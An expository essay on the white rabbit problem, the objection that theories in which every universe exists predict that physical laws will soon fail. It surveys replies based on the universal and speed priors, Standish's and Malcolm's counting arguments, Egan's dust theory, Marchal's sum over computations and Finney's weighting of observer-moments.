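# The white rabbit problem: do theories in which every universe exists predict disorder?

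## What the white rabbit problem is

The white rabbit problem is an objection to ensemble theories, according to which all universes of some very broad kind exist, including ours. If every possible universe exists, then for each universe whose laws always hold, there seem to be a great many that match it up to some moment, after which those laws fail. Inhabitants cannot tell beforehand which kind of universe they live in. An ensemble theory therefore seems to predict that the laws of nature will soon fail, yet they continue to hold. In this literature, a white rabbit is an observed event that breaks laws that had held until then, though some writers use flying rabbits, dragons or exploding cows as their example.

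Nobody can visit other universes and count them, so the dispute is one of philosophy and probability. Ensemble theories offer an explanation of why the world has these laws and no others, a question ordinary physics does not address. If the objection succeeds, anyone who accepts that explanation has no reason to expect the same laws to hold tomorrow.

### Two ensemble theories

The physicist Max Tegmark proposed that every mathematical structure exists physically in *Is "the theory of everything" merely the ultimate ensemble theory?* (1998). A mathematical structure is whatever a set of axioms describes, regardless of notation; the whole numbers with addition and multiplication are one example. Tegmark equates physical existence with mathematical existence, which requires only that a structure's axioms not contradict one another. In his theory, some structures are rich enough to contain parts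 that think, and we are such parts.

Tegmark wanted to avoid an arbitrary choice. Anyone who holds that only some structures are physically real has to explain why those are real and the others aren't. They have to explain, for example, why the proton outweighs the electron about 1,836 times when a ratio of 1,996 is equally consistent, and why there are three dimensions of space and one of time when there could be 17 and 5. If all the structures exist, we only have to explain our own position among them. The proposal also addresses fine tuning, the apparent fact that small changes to the constants of physics would make life impossible. Habitable structures exist along with all the others, and observers find themselves in the habitable ones.

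Predictions then come from counting. Suppose an observer has perceived Y so far and wants the probability of perceiving X next. In the simplest case, Tegmark's rule is to go through every structure, every observer in it and every moment of that observer's life, giving weight 1 to each case in which the observer perceives Y and then X, and 0 to every other case. Scaling the totals so that they add up to one gives the probabilities. Tegmark expects us to live in the most "generic" structure that fits our observations, and notes that making this exact requires some form of measure, a rule for how much weight each universe, or set of universes, gets in calculating probabilities.

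In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (1997), Jürgen Schmidhuber imagines a Great Programmer who runs every possible program on a universal machine, a computer that can run any program given enough time and memory. He treats each program's output as the history of a universe, written out state by state with a finite number of symbols per state. A single short program can run all the others. It gives the first program every second step of computing time, the second program every second one of the remaining steps, and so on, so that each program gets as far as anyone likes, given enough time.

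Schmidhuber addressed a puzzle about how much information it takes to specify a universe. If physics contains real chance, a program that produced only our universe would have to include the outcome of every chance event since the big bang, which would make it enormously long. A program that runs every universe needs no such list, because it produces all the outcomes in different universes. Specifying all universes together would therefore take less information than specifying almost any one of them.

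Writers disagree about how the two ensembles relate. In *Why Occam's Razor*, Russell Standish points out that one can write a structure's axioms as a string of bits and have a program list the theorems. He concludes that Tegmark's ensemble lies inside Schmidhuber's, though he admits in a footnote that such structures are only part of mathematics. When he circulated a draft on the Everything list, an email group for discussing theories of this kind, Chris Maloney objected that pairing off the members of two sets does not put one set inside the other, any more than pairing apples with oranges does. Standish (1999) answered in *White Rabbits and QM* that the correspondence was a true isomorphism, but allowed that Tegmark's ensemble is the less well defined of the two. The white rabbit objection threatens both ensembles but is easier to state for strings of symbols.

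### The objection

Let someone keep a record of the world as a series of yes/no events. The argument then runs as follows.

1. Every possible history exists, each in some universe.
2. The record so far is long, and every event in it fits a certain set of laws.
3. The next 100 events can go 2^100 ways, or about 1.27 × 10^30. By step 1, each of these continuations happens in some universe whose record up to now is identical.
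4. The laws settle the outcome of every event, so exactly one continuation keeps them.
5. Nothing in the record shows which continuation comes next, so each has the same probability.
6. The probability that the laws survive the next 100 events is therefore 1 in 2^100, or about 8 in 10^31.
7. In our world the laws have survived far more than 100 events. If steps 2 to 6 are sound, that is overwhelming evidence against step 1.

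Even for ten more events instead of 100, the same calculation puts the probability that the laws continue to hold below one in a thousand. The probability also stays very small if the laws leave some events to chance. If they determine only half of the 100 events, then 2^50 continuations are lawful and the probability rises to about 9 in 10^16.

Counting every continuation equally predicts mostly noise, with an occasional miracle. A typical continuation would contain no rabbits, but about half of its events would break the laws, in no pattern. Standish (1999) similarly remarked in *White Rabbits, Measure and Max* that a fault in a universe's program would usually produce only noise, and that a recognisable flying rabbit requires a very special arrangement of bits.

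The test of an ensemble theory has to be what share of observers, in some sense of "share", see what we see. A defender might reply that somebody in the ensemble is bound to have a perfect record, and that we are those people. But the ensemble also contains observers with every other record, so if the existence of an observer with our record were enough, no observation could count for or against the theory. Tegmark could not accept this, because he presents the theory as testable.

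### Leslie's argument and the origin of the name

The philosopher John Leslie published the objection in *Universes* (1989), before either Tegmark or Schmidhuber wrote on the subject. In section 4.69, he argues against David Lewis's modal realism, the view that every possible world is as real as ours, and against the suggestion that reality is least arbitrary if all possibilities exist. Leslie replies that there would then be worlds that behave like ours up to this moment and afterwards become so disorderly that most predictions fail. Frogs would appear out of nothing, stones would drift upwards in spirals, and cows would explode. The people in those worlds would have had the same evidence as we have, and would have reasoned from it just as well.

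Leslie claims that disorderly worlds cover a far greater "range" than orderly ones. He saw that he could not simply say there are more of them, because both numbers may be infinite. Standish takes "range" to mean measure, an idea familiar from geometry. The first millimetre of a metre ruler contains as many points as the whole ruler, in the sense that the points can be paired off without remainder, but a pin dropped at random on the ruler lands in that millimetre one time in a thousand. Length is a measure on the points of the ruler. Leslie's argument needs a similar measure on worlds, and the passage relies on intuition for it.

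Leslie's conclusion also differs from step 7 above. Philosophers have long known that induction, the practice of expecting the future to resemble the past, is hard to justify. Leslie thinks it becomes "altogether untrustworthy" if all possible worlds exist, and that this is reason enough to reject any position that leads to it. A determined sceptic could accept that induction is untrustworthy and still believe that all possible worlds exist. That belief is harder to keep under the version from evidence, because every further lawful event multiplies the odds against it.

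Leslie's book also treats a narrower theory as fairly attractive, in which many universes have different physical constants and observers exist only in the few that suit them. If these universes all share the same basic laws and keep them, cows will not explode tomorrow in any of them. The problem in this form arises only for theories broad enough to include universes that are lawful for a time and lawless afterwards.

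Standish calls the difficulty Leslie's "failure of induction" and traces its other name, the White Rabbit paradox, to *Conscience et mécanisme*, a 1995 technical report from Brussels by Bruno Marchal. The name presumably alludes to Lewis Carroll. In a message announcing that the text was online, Marchal (2004) described it as a thesis that had been neither defended nor attacked.

The problem was given several more names on the Everything list. By July 1999 Standish and Alastair Malcolm were discussing "flying rabbit universes" and the "rabbit paradox" there. Malcolm (2000), in *WR/Induction failure problem*, posted part of a correspondence with Leslie and gave "dragon universes problem" as an alternative. Five years later a newcomer, Brian Holtz, wrote of the "Induction / Dragon / Exploding Cow problem", and Marchal (2005), in *possible solution to modal realism's problem of induction*, replied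 that it was equivalent to the white rabbit problem the list had been discussing.

### Why the need for observers is not enough

Most people first reply that nobody lives in chaos, so nobody should expect to see it. This is partly right. According to Tegmark, a structure can contain observers only if it has a minimum of complexity, predictability and stability. Predictability includes simple expectations, such as that an empty desk will stay empty for the next second and not turn into an elephant. A creature that could not rely on such things could hardly think, so we can exclude completely disordered universes.

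Requiring that an observer survive doesn't rule out enough of the disorderly continuations. Suppose that an observer's survival through the next 100 events depends on 40 of them going as the laws require. The other 60 can each go either way, so there are 2^60 continuations with a living observer, and only one is lawful throughout. If these are equally likely, the chance of the lawful one is about 9 in 10^19. Even if survival depended on 90 of the 100 events, the chance would be only 1 in 1,024.

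The order we see goes far beyond what we need. Schmidhuber observes that each electron appears to behave like every other, though people could presumably get by if a few behaved differently. In the 1999 exchange, Malcolm worried about rabbits under the floorboards or in the Andromeda galaxy, where they would endanger nobody. This surplus order is awkward for Tegmark's theory, because Tegmark writes that any fine tuning clearly shown to be unnecessary for observers would rule the theory out at once. Tegmark's examples are physical constants and the number of dimensions, but laws without exceptions look like the same kind of excess, unless some measure makes them typical.

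Another difficulty is that we can infer something about the past and present from the existence of observers now, but very little about the future. Tegmark suggests that most observers evolved, because processes that make observers multiply greatly increase their numbers, and evolution requires a long period of fairly reliable conditions. This might explain why the past was orderly, but it does not rule out bizarre events tomorrow, such as a cow exploding, that most observers would survive and remember.

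A participant in *Why are laws of physics stable?* (2021), a later thread on the Everything list, raised the same worry that the need for observers does not explain why the laws should stay stable in future. John Clark answered that the world is not stable anyway, because space is expanding at an accelerating rate and black holes evaporate. But physicists derive both expansion and evaporation from the laws, whereas the white rabbit problem concerns the laws themselves ceasing to hold.

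### White rabbits and Boltzmann brains

A better-known puzzle in cosmology is similar. The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann suggested that the cosmos as a whole is in thermal equilibrium, a state of featureless disorder, and that our orderly region is a huge and very rare random fluctuation. As Leslie explains in section 4.72, small fluctuations are vastly more common than large ones. A lone brain with false memories of a happy life, which physicists now call a Boltzmann brain, is a much smaller departure from disorder than a universe full of stars. If Boltzmann were right, I should conclude that the order around me extends hardly any further than my present experience.

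The white rabbit and Boltzmann brain problems both arise because a theory seems to give most observers much less order than we find. A Boltzmann brain breaks no physical laws, and we can use the ordinary physics of heat to work out how rare it is. A white rabbit is a failure of physical law, so we can't use physics to work out how often one should appear. An onlooker might not know which had occurred. One of Standish's examples of physical law breaking down is a fire-breathing dragon that forms out of air molecules, but a sufficiently improbable fluctuation could produce the same sight without breaking any law.

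Because of this difference, better cosmology can solve the Boltzmann brain problem. Leslie describes an attempt by the physicist Paul Davies, who argued that the local order observers need is most likely to arise within order on the largest scale, so an observer should expect a smooth universe all around. Leslie draws a general condition from this: the chance that a randomly chosen universe has the features you seem to see must be greater than the chance that you do not really see them. No discovery about our own universe could solve the white rabbit problem this way, because the ensemble also contains universes in which that discovery holds for a while and then fails.

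### Equal counting

The example gave every continuation the same probability. Kolmogorov complexity makes it easiest to see what that assumption implies. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen universal machine. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity because a one-line program prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. Changing the machine changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount, because a program for one machine will run on another with a suitable translating program in front of it.

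There are too few short programs to describe most strings. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−c) programs shorter than n−c bits, so fewer than one string in 2^c has a program more than c bits shorter than itself. Of the possible continuations of 100 events, fewer than one in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter. Schmidhuber makes the argument for strings of three symbols and extends it to programs that can use the whole past as input. Even then, most futures have no description much shorter than themselves, which means that they are unrelated to the past. Schmidhuber concludes that learning from experience is impossible in most universes.

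Equal counting therefore puts nearly all the probability on histories whose complexity is close to the maximum possible. Schmidhuber proved that such histories are the overwhelming majority, but he still hoped that our universe would stay regular because he weighted programs by a universal prior, which favours short ones. A contributor to *White Rabbit vs. Tegmark*, another thread on the Everything list, distrusted that choice, suspecting that the inhabitants of a very complex universe would find reasons to call the opposite weighting natural. The contributor added that the white rabbit argument is itself little more than an assertion that measures favouring complexity are the natural ones. Counting every continuation once is already a choice of measure, and the proposed answers dispute that choice.

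## Giving short descriptions more weight: Schmidhuber, Standish and Malcolm

Equal counting treats the next 100 events as 100 separate free choices. The result is very different if we count programs, because one short program can determine all 100 events. Schmidhuber and Standish answer the white rabbit problem by giving most weight to worlds with short programs, and Malcolm reaches a similar answer by counting axioms.

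### The universal prior

If a universal machine's program is written by tossing a fair coin once for each bit the machine reads, the chance of getting a particular program of L bits is 2^-L. A given 10-bit program comes up about once in a thousand tries, and a given 20-bit program about once in a million. Hal Finney argued in *Why no white talking rabbits?* (2004), a thread on the Everything list, that this greater weight for short programs follows from treating all program tapes equally. If a machine reads only the first L bits of an infinite random tape, the remaining bits make no difference, so it runs the same program on every tape that begins with those L bits. Jesse Mazer replied that a machine that never halts might eventually read every bit.

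In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), Schmidhuber uses machines that read a new bit only when an instruction requests one. A program that stops requesting bits is complete, even if it then runs for ever. Such programs are self-delimiting, meaning that they encode where they end, so no complete program is the beginning of a longer one. Other programs keep reading for ever, as Mazer suspected, but they have read only finitely many bits when they have printed any finite stretch of output.

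The universal prior of a string x is the probability that a coin-tossed program prints x first. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, gives it as

M(x) = Σ 2^-l(p),

where the sum runs over every p whose output starts with x. Here p is a program, or the part of one that the machine has read by the time x is complete, and l(p) is its length in bits. For someone who has observed x, the probability that y comes next is M(xy)/M(x).

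Leonid Levin proved that the total weight of all the halting programs for a string is within a constant factor of 2^-K, where K is the string's Kolmogorov complexity. The shortest programs therefore supply most of the weight. Ignoring that constant, a history with a complexity of 1,000 bits outweighs one of 1,100 bits by a factor of 2^100.

Tegmark suggested giving all mathematical structures equal weight. Schmidhuber objected that infinitely many structures cannot all have the same probability unless that probability is zero. Mazer pointed out that if finite programs could somehow count equally, we should expect laws more complex than any rule we could think of, because only finitely many programs are shorter than any given length and infinitely many are longer.

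### The weight of the exceptions

Suppose a law takes p bits to write down, so the lawful world has weight 2^-p. A program for a world with exceptions needs the same law, a switch of c bits that turns on a list of exceptions, and the list itself, which takes l bits. That world has weight 2^-(p+c+l).

There are many possible lists, but each must be self-delimiting so that the machine stops reading in the right place. By the Kraft inequality, the weights 2^-l of all self-delimiting lists add up to at most 1. The exception worlds therefore have a combined weight of at most 2^-(p+c), which is 2^-c times the weight of the lawful world.

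If c is 20, the exception worlds together have less than a millionth of the lawful world's weight. A world with one particular 100-bit list has 2^-120 of the lawful world's weight, or about 8 parts in 10^37. If these are the only programs, the chance that the laws hold for the next 100 events is better than 999,999 in a million, compared with 1 in 2^100 under equal counting.

The lists have to use some of their bits to mark where they end. One code that Schmidhuber describes writes the length of a string in binary with each digit doubled, then 01 as a marker, then the string itself. The five-bit string 01101 takes 13 bits in this code. A commenter in the online discussion *Born rule or universal prior?* made a similar point about hypotheses in which n random bits are followed by lawful ones. The description has to include n, which takes about log n extra bits. Describing a lawful world that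 breaks down after a billion events likewise takes about 30 extra bits to specify when the breakdown happens.

The weak point is c, because its value depends on the machine. In an older message that Mazer quoted in the 2004 thread, the writer noted that for any given string, one can build a universal machine that makes the string's complexity as large or as small as one likes. On some machines exceptions might be on by default, and the programmer would need an extra instruction to turn them off. That would make c negative, and with c at −20 the exception worlds could outweigh the lawful one by up to a million to one. Paddy Leahy objected that we can get whatever answer we like by picking the right measure, and the same objection could be made to the choice of machine.

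On any machine, M can assign the lawful outcome a probability of one half or less only a limited number of times. The lawful program produces the whole record, however long, so the probability M assigns to the record never falls below 2^-p. That probability is the product of the probabilities M assigned to each event in turn. Each time M assigned the lawful outcome one half or less, the product at least halved, so this can have happened at most p times. If the law takes 1,000 bits, there are at most 1,000 such events in all of history. A different machine changes p but cannot make it infinite. This is a simple case of a theorem by Ray Solomonoff, who first proposed priors of this kind. Under the theorem, predictions from M converge on the true probabilities whenever those are computable. The bound limits how many uncertain events there are but not when they occur, so it doesn't rule one out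 tomorrow.

### Schmidhuber's speed prior

The universal prior takes no account of how long a program runs. Schmidhuber finds this implausible, since a Great Programmer would presumably have limited resources, and so he proposed the speed prior. It rests on a new dovetailer, as a program that runs all the others is called. In phase i, Schmidhuber's dovetailer runs every program of length l, up to i bits, for 2^(i−l) steps. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before and gets half the weight:

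S(x) = Σ 2^-i S_i(x),

where i runs over all phases and S_i(x) is the summed weight, 2^-l(p) each, of the programs that print x during phase i. As a result, everything that takes longer than time t to compute has a total weight inversely proportional to t.

Length now counts twice, because an extra bit halves a program's weight and also halves the time it gets to run in each phase, which delays its output until a later phase with half the weight. Running about a thousand times as long therefore lowers a program's weight as much as five extra bits do. If running times are similar, the 20-bit switch now reduces the weight of the exception worlds to about 2^-40 of the lawful world's, or one part in a trillion.

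Wei Dai (2000), in *on formally describable universes and measures*, pointed out that the double penalty also applies to real chance. Dai compared two programs with the same laws. Program X reads fresh bits from the tape to decide chance events. Program Y uses a pseudorandom generator, a short program whose output merely looks random, as the digits of π do. After 100 two-way chance events, X has split into 2^100 histories. The universal prior gives each history 2^-100 of X's weight, so together they keep all of it. The speed prior gives each about 2^-200, so together they keep only about 2^-100. The generator lowers Y's weight only once, not at every chance event, so Y soon outweighs X.

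Schmidhuber accepts that everything that looks random in our universe comes from a fast pseudorandom generator. Dai thought this was a reason for reducing probability by a factor of 2 per bit instead of 4, because if all randomness were of this kind, one could in theory compute the entire history of the universe from a single tea leaf. Schmidhuber had already replied that even the more generous priors give vanishing probability to truly random universes. This is true of each such universe individually, but Dai was concerned with their total probability. In his paper, Schmidhuber allows that under one of those priors the most complex universes keep some probability as a group.

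Schmidhuber drew several predictions from the speed prior:

- The moments at which neutrons decay, and the results of measurements on entangled particles, follow a hidden pattern that a short, fast program could produce.
- The chance that the universe will last 2^n times longer than it has so far is at most 2^-n, unless its early states were unusually hard to compute.
- Large-scale quantum computation will not work well, because it would need too much computing in parallel universes.

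Nobody has found the hidden pattern. In *Is Quantum Randomness Algorithmic Random?*, Calude and Dinneen looked for a difference between quantum and software-generated randomness, and called their conclusions tentative. Failing to find a pattern would not show that none exists, since no test can exclude every possible generator. Schmidhuber concedes that his prediction of a pattern can be verified but not necessarily refuted within any fixed time, and in an earlier paper he says that his prediction about the universe's duration cannot be verified.

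The prediction about quantum computing is easier to test. In 2019 Google announced that a quantum processor had performed a calculation that was impractical for ordinary computers, though some researchers disputed this. In a later lecture, Serious Science's *Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber allows that machines for simulating quantum systems may work well, and limits the prediction to the universal quantum computers that people hope to use for breaking codes. As of 2026, nobody has publicly shown a quantum computer that can break the codes in everyday use. That is weak evidence for the speed prior, because controlling errors in a large quantum machine is difficult whichever prior is right.

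The prediction also depends on what sort of computer runs the universes. A correspondent on the list noted that a quantum computer produces some strings much faster than an ordinary one, and imagined a computer that duplicates itself whenever it reads a new bit, on which a speed prior would no longer imply that randomness is fake. Schmidhuber (2000) answered that endless duplication leads to uncountable sets, and that we have no evidence that we need them. But assuming an ordinary computer already means assuming that quantum computation takes a lot of computing time, which is most of what the prediction claims.

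A penalty on running time doesn't have to rule out chance altogether. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016) introduces a variant that can predict sequences drawn from a probability law, if a computer can estimate the probabilities reasonably fast. The universal prior doesn't depend on any of these predictions being true, so the 2^-c bound on exceptions would still hold if a large quantum computer worked.

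### Standish's unread bits

Schmidhuber assumes a machine that runs the programs. Standish (1999), in *White Rabbits, Measure and Max*, tried to do without one. In this proposal, every infinite string of bits exists and all of them count equally, but an observer reads only the first n bits and ignores the rest. The strings that share those n bits look alike to the observer, and together they make up 2^-n of the ensemble. Strings that start with 101, for example, are one eighth of the total. A world that an observer can make sense of from a few bits therefore makes up much more of the ensemble than one that takes many bits.

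*Why Occam's Razor* develops this into a formula. Standish treats an observer as a rule O that turns strings into meanings. The observer has to finish in a finite time and so can read only finitely many bits. The weight of a meaning s is then

P(s) = Σ 2^-|p|,

where the sum runs over the strings p that O turns into s, and |p| is the number of bits O reads in doing so. If O happens to be a universal machine, this is the universal prior again.

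Giving the strings equal weight does not by itself favor lawful worlds. If an observer read one bit per event, each continuation of 100 events would again have the same weight, as in the original objection. Lawful worlds gain weight only if O reads the bits as something like a program, in which a few bits fix many events. But people perceive light and sound, not the code of their universe. Standish adds that we evolved to classify things reliably despite errors in the data, for example to tell a lion from a lion-shaped rock. This may explain why we overlook small irregularities, but we would still notice large ones, such as a cow exploding in front of us.

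Malcolm has a better reason for counting descriptions of laws. Malcolm distinguishes describing a world by its objects and experiences from describing it by its laws plus any exceptions. The objection depends on counting the first kind of description, whose terms reflect how our species happened to evolve. If every universe exists, there is no reason to favour one species' categories. There may be no reason to favour our way of writing down laws either, but Malcolm's argument at least means that both sides must justify how they count.

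Standish also estimates how long a rabbit's description would be. A description of the dragon made of air would have to give the states of some 10^30 molecules, so its weight would be correspondingly tiny. In 1999 Standish put the figure for a flying rabbit at about 10^23 bits, arguing that its description cannot be compressed because no physical process produced it. That does not follow, because a string can have a short description whether or not physics produced it.

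A program could instead contain the instruction "add a dragon here". Specifying one cubic metre and one second in the history of the observable universe takes about 330 bits. Describing the dragon takes more, but the program doesn't have to list its molecules. An animal's genome fits into several billion bits, and the program could grow the animal from it under the ordinary laws and then copy the result into the air. That shortens the description from 10^30 bits to about 10^10. Standish also counts the bits for one exact arrangement of molecules, though a vast number of arrangements would look like the same dragon.

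A weight of 2^-(10^10) is still small enough that we can ignore dragons, but simpler exceptions take far fewer bits to describe. To suspend gravity for one second, a program needs about 60 bits to specify which second, plus the instruction. The 2^-c bound covers exceptions with short descriptions as well as long ones, so it is a better guide than the dragon example.

### Malcolm's counting arguments

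Malcolm had raised the problem in early July 1999 in *Devil's advocate against Max Tegmark's hypothesis*. Malcolm's example was a "contrived" universe that comes into existence in, say, 1850, with a list of every particle's position and momentum that happens to agree with the laws of physics. Such a list could equally include a white rabbit scuttling across a ceiling, and lists with oddities seem to far outnumber those without. Jacques Mallah replied that a bare list performs no computation, because its states do not cause one another, so nobody would live in such a universe if consciousness requires computation.

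The universal prior deals with these lists without any theory of consciousness. After a lawful record of r bits, all the bare lists that agree with it have a combined weight of at most 2^-r. The lawful world still has weight 2^-p, so it outweighs them once r exceeds p, which soon happens. Mallah's reply also does not cover the more troublesome case of a world that runs on laws but has a few exceptions added.

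When Standish proposed the unread bits, Malcolm replied with a condition. Suppose it takes n bits to describe our universe and, on a suitable average, m bits to describe each contrived universe that would seem similar to us. If there are N contrived universes, their total weight is N × 2^-m, while ours is 2^-n. We should expect to be in the lawful universe only if N is smaller than 2^(m−n). Malcolm could imagine this holding for rabbits that someone might see. But universes whose rabbits are out of sight, in Andromeda for instance, would count too, and although each weighs very little, there are so many that together they might outweigh ours.

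They cannot do so if their descriptions are self-delimiting and c is reasonably large. The Kraft inequality limits the total weight of all the lists to at most 1, including those that put a rabbit somewhere unseen, such as Andromeda. Malcolm's condition is therefore met however many places a rabbit could appear.

Standish's reply the next day did not use this result. Standish supposed that a contrived universe runs a program like our universe's, but with a bug that makes it go on to process the unread bits. Such a program is no longer than the correct one, so Standish conceded that it has the same measure. In the example, c is then zero and the bound does not help. Standish asked how many buggy programs there are for each correct one, counting only those that work well enough to support consciousness, but gave no answer. Standish argued instead that the bug would usually produce noise, which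 would not strike us as anything wrong. This makes flying rabbits rare, but physicists would notice noise in their measurements if it were large enough to matter. The argument therefore works only if the noise is too small to detect or follows stable odds, like the chance events in Dai's program X.

Malcolm found the reply persuasive, after first explaining why it had seemed to fail. Suppose the unread bits are divided into segments of 10^24 bits, and one in every 10^100 segments would produce a flying rabbit. A stretch of 10^124 bits would then contain one on average, and an infinite string would almost certainly contain one somewhere. Malcolm now thought it more likely that only a finite number of different rabbits could ever be visible, which would leave them infinitely thinly spread along the string. A simpler argument is that an observer sees only a finite part of the string. A person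 whose world used up a billion segments in a lifetime would have about a 1 in 10^91 chance of meeting a rabbit. This estimate relies on the figure of one in 10^100, which Malcolm gave only as an illustration.

In May 2000 Malcolm sent Leslie a version that counts axioms. Our universe, A, needs m axioms. Universe B, which is the same until its laws suddenly change, needs p more axioms, making m + p. Malcolm considers all combinations of up to n axioms, where n is larger than m + p. For both universes, any axioms after the first m + p places are free to describe unrelated things. The p places before those are also free for A, but B requires particular axioms there, so more combinations contain A than contain B. If there were k possible axioms for each place, about k^p times as many combinations would contain A.

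This compares A with a single B, but there could be up to k^p different universes that follow our laws for a time and then each break them differently, and together they might cancel the whole advantage. Malcolm's argument works only if most ways of filling the p places have nothing to do with our universe. Malcolm suggests that the free axioms mostly involve entirely new variables, and it is plausible that an axiom picked at random would not concern our universe. But the share of axioms that do interfere with our laws plays the same role as 2^-c, and it depends on the language in which the axioms are written.

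## Counting experiences instead of universes: dust theory, Marchal, Finney and Müller

Giving short programs more weight makes universes with exceptions to their laws rare. But one very short program, the dovetailer, runs all the others and so produces every computable universe. Its output contains our lawful history and also every history in which a cow explodes tomorrow. If we treat that whole output as a single universe, it has a shorter program than ours and therefore more weight. Someone living inside it can't use that weight to predict tomorrow, because it contains both the lawful and the lawless histories.

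### The cost of locating an observer

Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, uses the dovetailer to write all the universes into one string. He expects its program to be shorter than one for the standard model of particle physics, but the program alone is useless for prediction.

An even shorter program shows why. It writes the whole numbers in binary one after another: 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on. Its output contains every finite string somewhere, including a complete digital film of our universe if the universe is finite. But to say where the film starts, we would have to give the number whose binary digits make up the film, and that number is as long as the film.

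Hutter therefore adds up two lengths, that of the program q that generates the world and that of the program s that picks one observer's experience out of it. Among theories that reproduce everything the observer has seen so far, the best has the smallest

Length(q) + Length(s).

In an ordinary large universe, s can be short. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10^22 stars have ever existed, so it takes about 75 bits to pick out the Sun. Another 3 bits pick out the Earth from eight planets, and 33 more pick out one person from seven billion. The total is 111 bits, while a naive program for known physics might take perhaps 20,000 bytes, which Hutter thinks someone could shorten to a tenth of that. The 111 bits don't include the outcomes of any truly random events the observer has seen, which would add far more.

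For someone inside the dovetailer's output, s has to include the program of that person's own universe. Suppose the dovetailer takes d bits and our laws take p. Describing a lawful history then takes d + p bits, plus the observer's location. A history with exceptions also needs the c-bit switch and the list of exceptions. Both totals include the d bits, so they cancel out when we compare the two. If we give each complete description of n bits a weight of 2^-n, histories with exceptions have at most 2^-c of the lawful history's weight, just as they did when every universe had its own program.

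This answer works only if observers who are harder to locate count for less. Hutter's proof that short theories predict best doesn't establish this. It assumes that we are equally likely to be in the universe of any program up to some length and, for simplicity, considers only observers who see their entire universe. Such observers don't need locating, but people see very little of their universe, so we still need a reason to weight their experiences one way rather than another.

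### Dust theory

Dust theory uses no such weighting. It comes from Greg Egan's 1994 novel *Permutation City*, in which Paul Durham runs a computer simulation of himself out of order. The computer first calculates his state ten seconds ahead, then the states in between in reverse order. Egan admits in *The Dust Theory*, a later page of answers to readers, that this would almost certainly be impossible, because nobody could compute the later state without going through the earlier ones. The scene dramatises the idea that the order in which the states are computed makes no difference to what the simulated man experiences.

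If order in time doesn't matter, perhaps position in space doesn't either. The states of a mind could then be scattered across the universe like dust and still form a mind, as long as they correlated in the right way. Some readers objected that one conscious state has to cause the next, much as Mallah had objected to Malcolm's bare lists of particle positions. Egan answers that, on this theory, causality is nothing more than the correlations between states. He knows of no convincing refutation on purely logical grounds, but does not take the theory very seriously.

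Egan's own objection rests on the observation that our world has far simpler and more uniform laws than it would need just to contain observers with a lasting sense of their own existence. Egan argues that if every arrangement of dust containing such observers were real, those with chaos around the observers would outnumber those with uniform laws by billions to one. This is the white rabbit problem with arrangements in place of universes. Egan gives no calculation, but the earlier example of 60 events that an observer could survive either way suggests that billions is, if anything, too low.

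One reply is that only people who remember an orderly world would find dust theory puzzling, so anyone who discusses it must have an orderly past. That may be true, but the memories are part of the person's present state, and the dust contains that state followed by every possible next one. If all arrangements count equally, the person is far more likely to see disorder next, such as furniture starting to float, than continued order. The reply would also explain away any evidence, since anyone who draws a conclusion from an observation must have made that observation.

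Egan suspects that "there must be something else going on". He was dissatisfied with the theory but could never say precisely why, and he wrote the novel's ending to dramatise this. The theory lacks a measure on the arrangements.

### Marchal's sum over computations

Marchal starts from a narrower assumption, that a digital machine could reproduce whatever our minds depend on. Suppose a machine scans you, destroys the original and builds one copy of you in a red room and another in a blue room. Each copy will see one colour, but nothing you know beforehand lets you predict which you will see. Marchal calls this first-person indeterminacy.

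A dovetailer would put everyone in this position all the time. Infinitely many of the computations it runs pass through a state identical to your present one and then continue differently, so you cannot know which of them supports your mind. In a 2007 message to Schmidhuber and Tegmark, Marchal argued that the physical world we perceive must come from a "sum" over all these computations, as seen from the inside. He accused them both of assuming that each mind belongs to one universe.

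If Marchal is right, solving the problem requires showing that white rabbits are rare among the continuations of your present state, whichever programs those continuations come from. Showing that most universes are lawful, or that the lawful ones have most of the weight, is not enough.

Marchal also draws the stronger conclusion that the idea of a computable physical universe refutes itself. If the universe is computable, then so are our minds. In that case, what we perceive comes from infinitely many computations at once, and Marchal says that the result is "not necessarily" computable. This doesn't refute the idea, because a sum over infinitely many programs might still converge to a simple computable law, as predictions from the universal prior do in Solomonoff's theorem.

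The harder problem is how to take the sum. Marchal includes histories that receive unlimited outside input, which he says makes them a continuum. Brent Meeker asked on the list whether this infinity was uncountable, and whether it was realised or only potential. If it is uncountable, we need a measure, as with the points on a ruler, and the argument so far does not supply one.

In a 2005 summary, Marchal claimed that his thesis "almost" solved the problem. He had translated the argument into the modal logic of self-reference, which describes what a machine can prove about its own proofs. From this he derived rules for statements about physics, and he reported that they had so far agreed with quantum logics, the rules that statements about quantum measurements obey. If the derivation is correct, it is striking that computer science alone yields anything resembling quantum physics. But such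 rules specify which statements follow from which, not how probable disorderly events are. Marchal described the approach as highly technical and said that it turned the dragon problem into one of "arithmetical renormalization". In physics, renormalization is a way of getting finite answers out of infinite sums, but Marchal did not report having done the sum.

### Finney's weighting and the bacterium

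Hal Finney proposed a measure that applies directly to experiences. According to Marchal, Finney took observer-moments as fundamental and supposed that all of them exist. An observer-moment is one observer's total experience at one time. Finney represented each observer-moment by a finite string of bits and gave more weight to strings with low Kolmogorov complexity. A moment with a dragon in it should take more bits to describe than a similar moment without one, so experiences of dragons should be rare.

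Marchal agreed that the dragon disappears, "but then in one second I will be a bacteria!" A bacterium's state is presumably much simpler than a person's, and if its description is a million bits shorter, it has 2^1,000,000 times the weight. The same weighting would favour a person staring at a blank wall over one in a crowded street. Marchal also complained that it was unclear how the strings relate to experiences, and so how anyone could use them to make personal predictions.

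Hutter's figures weaken the first objection. The shortest description of a person's observer-moment may be a program for the laws of physics followed by directions for locating the person. A bacterium's description needs the same laws and similar directions, so it might be no shorter. But Finney's weighting still doesn't connect my next experience with the one I am having now.

The list's distinction between absolute and relative sampling concerns this connection. Both come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, that each of us should reason as if chosen at random from some class of observers. In absolute sampling, I reason as if my observer-moment were chosen at random from all observer-moments, in proportion to their weights. In relative sampling, I take my present moment as given and reason as if the next were chosen only from those that continue it.

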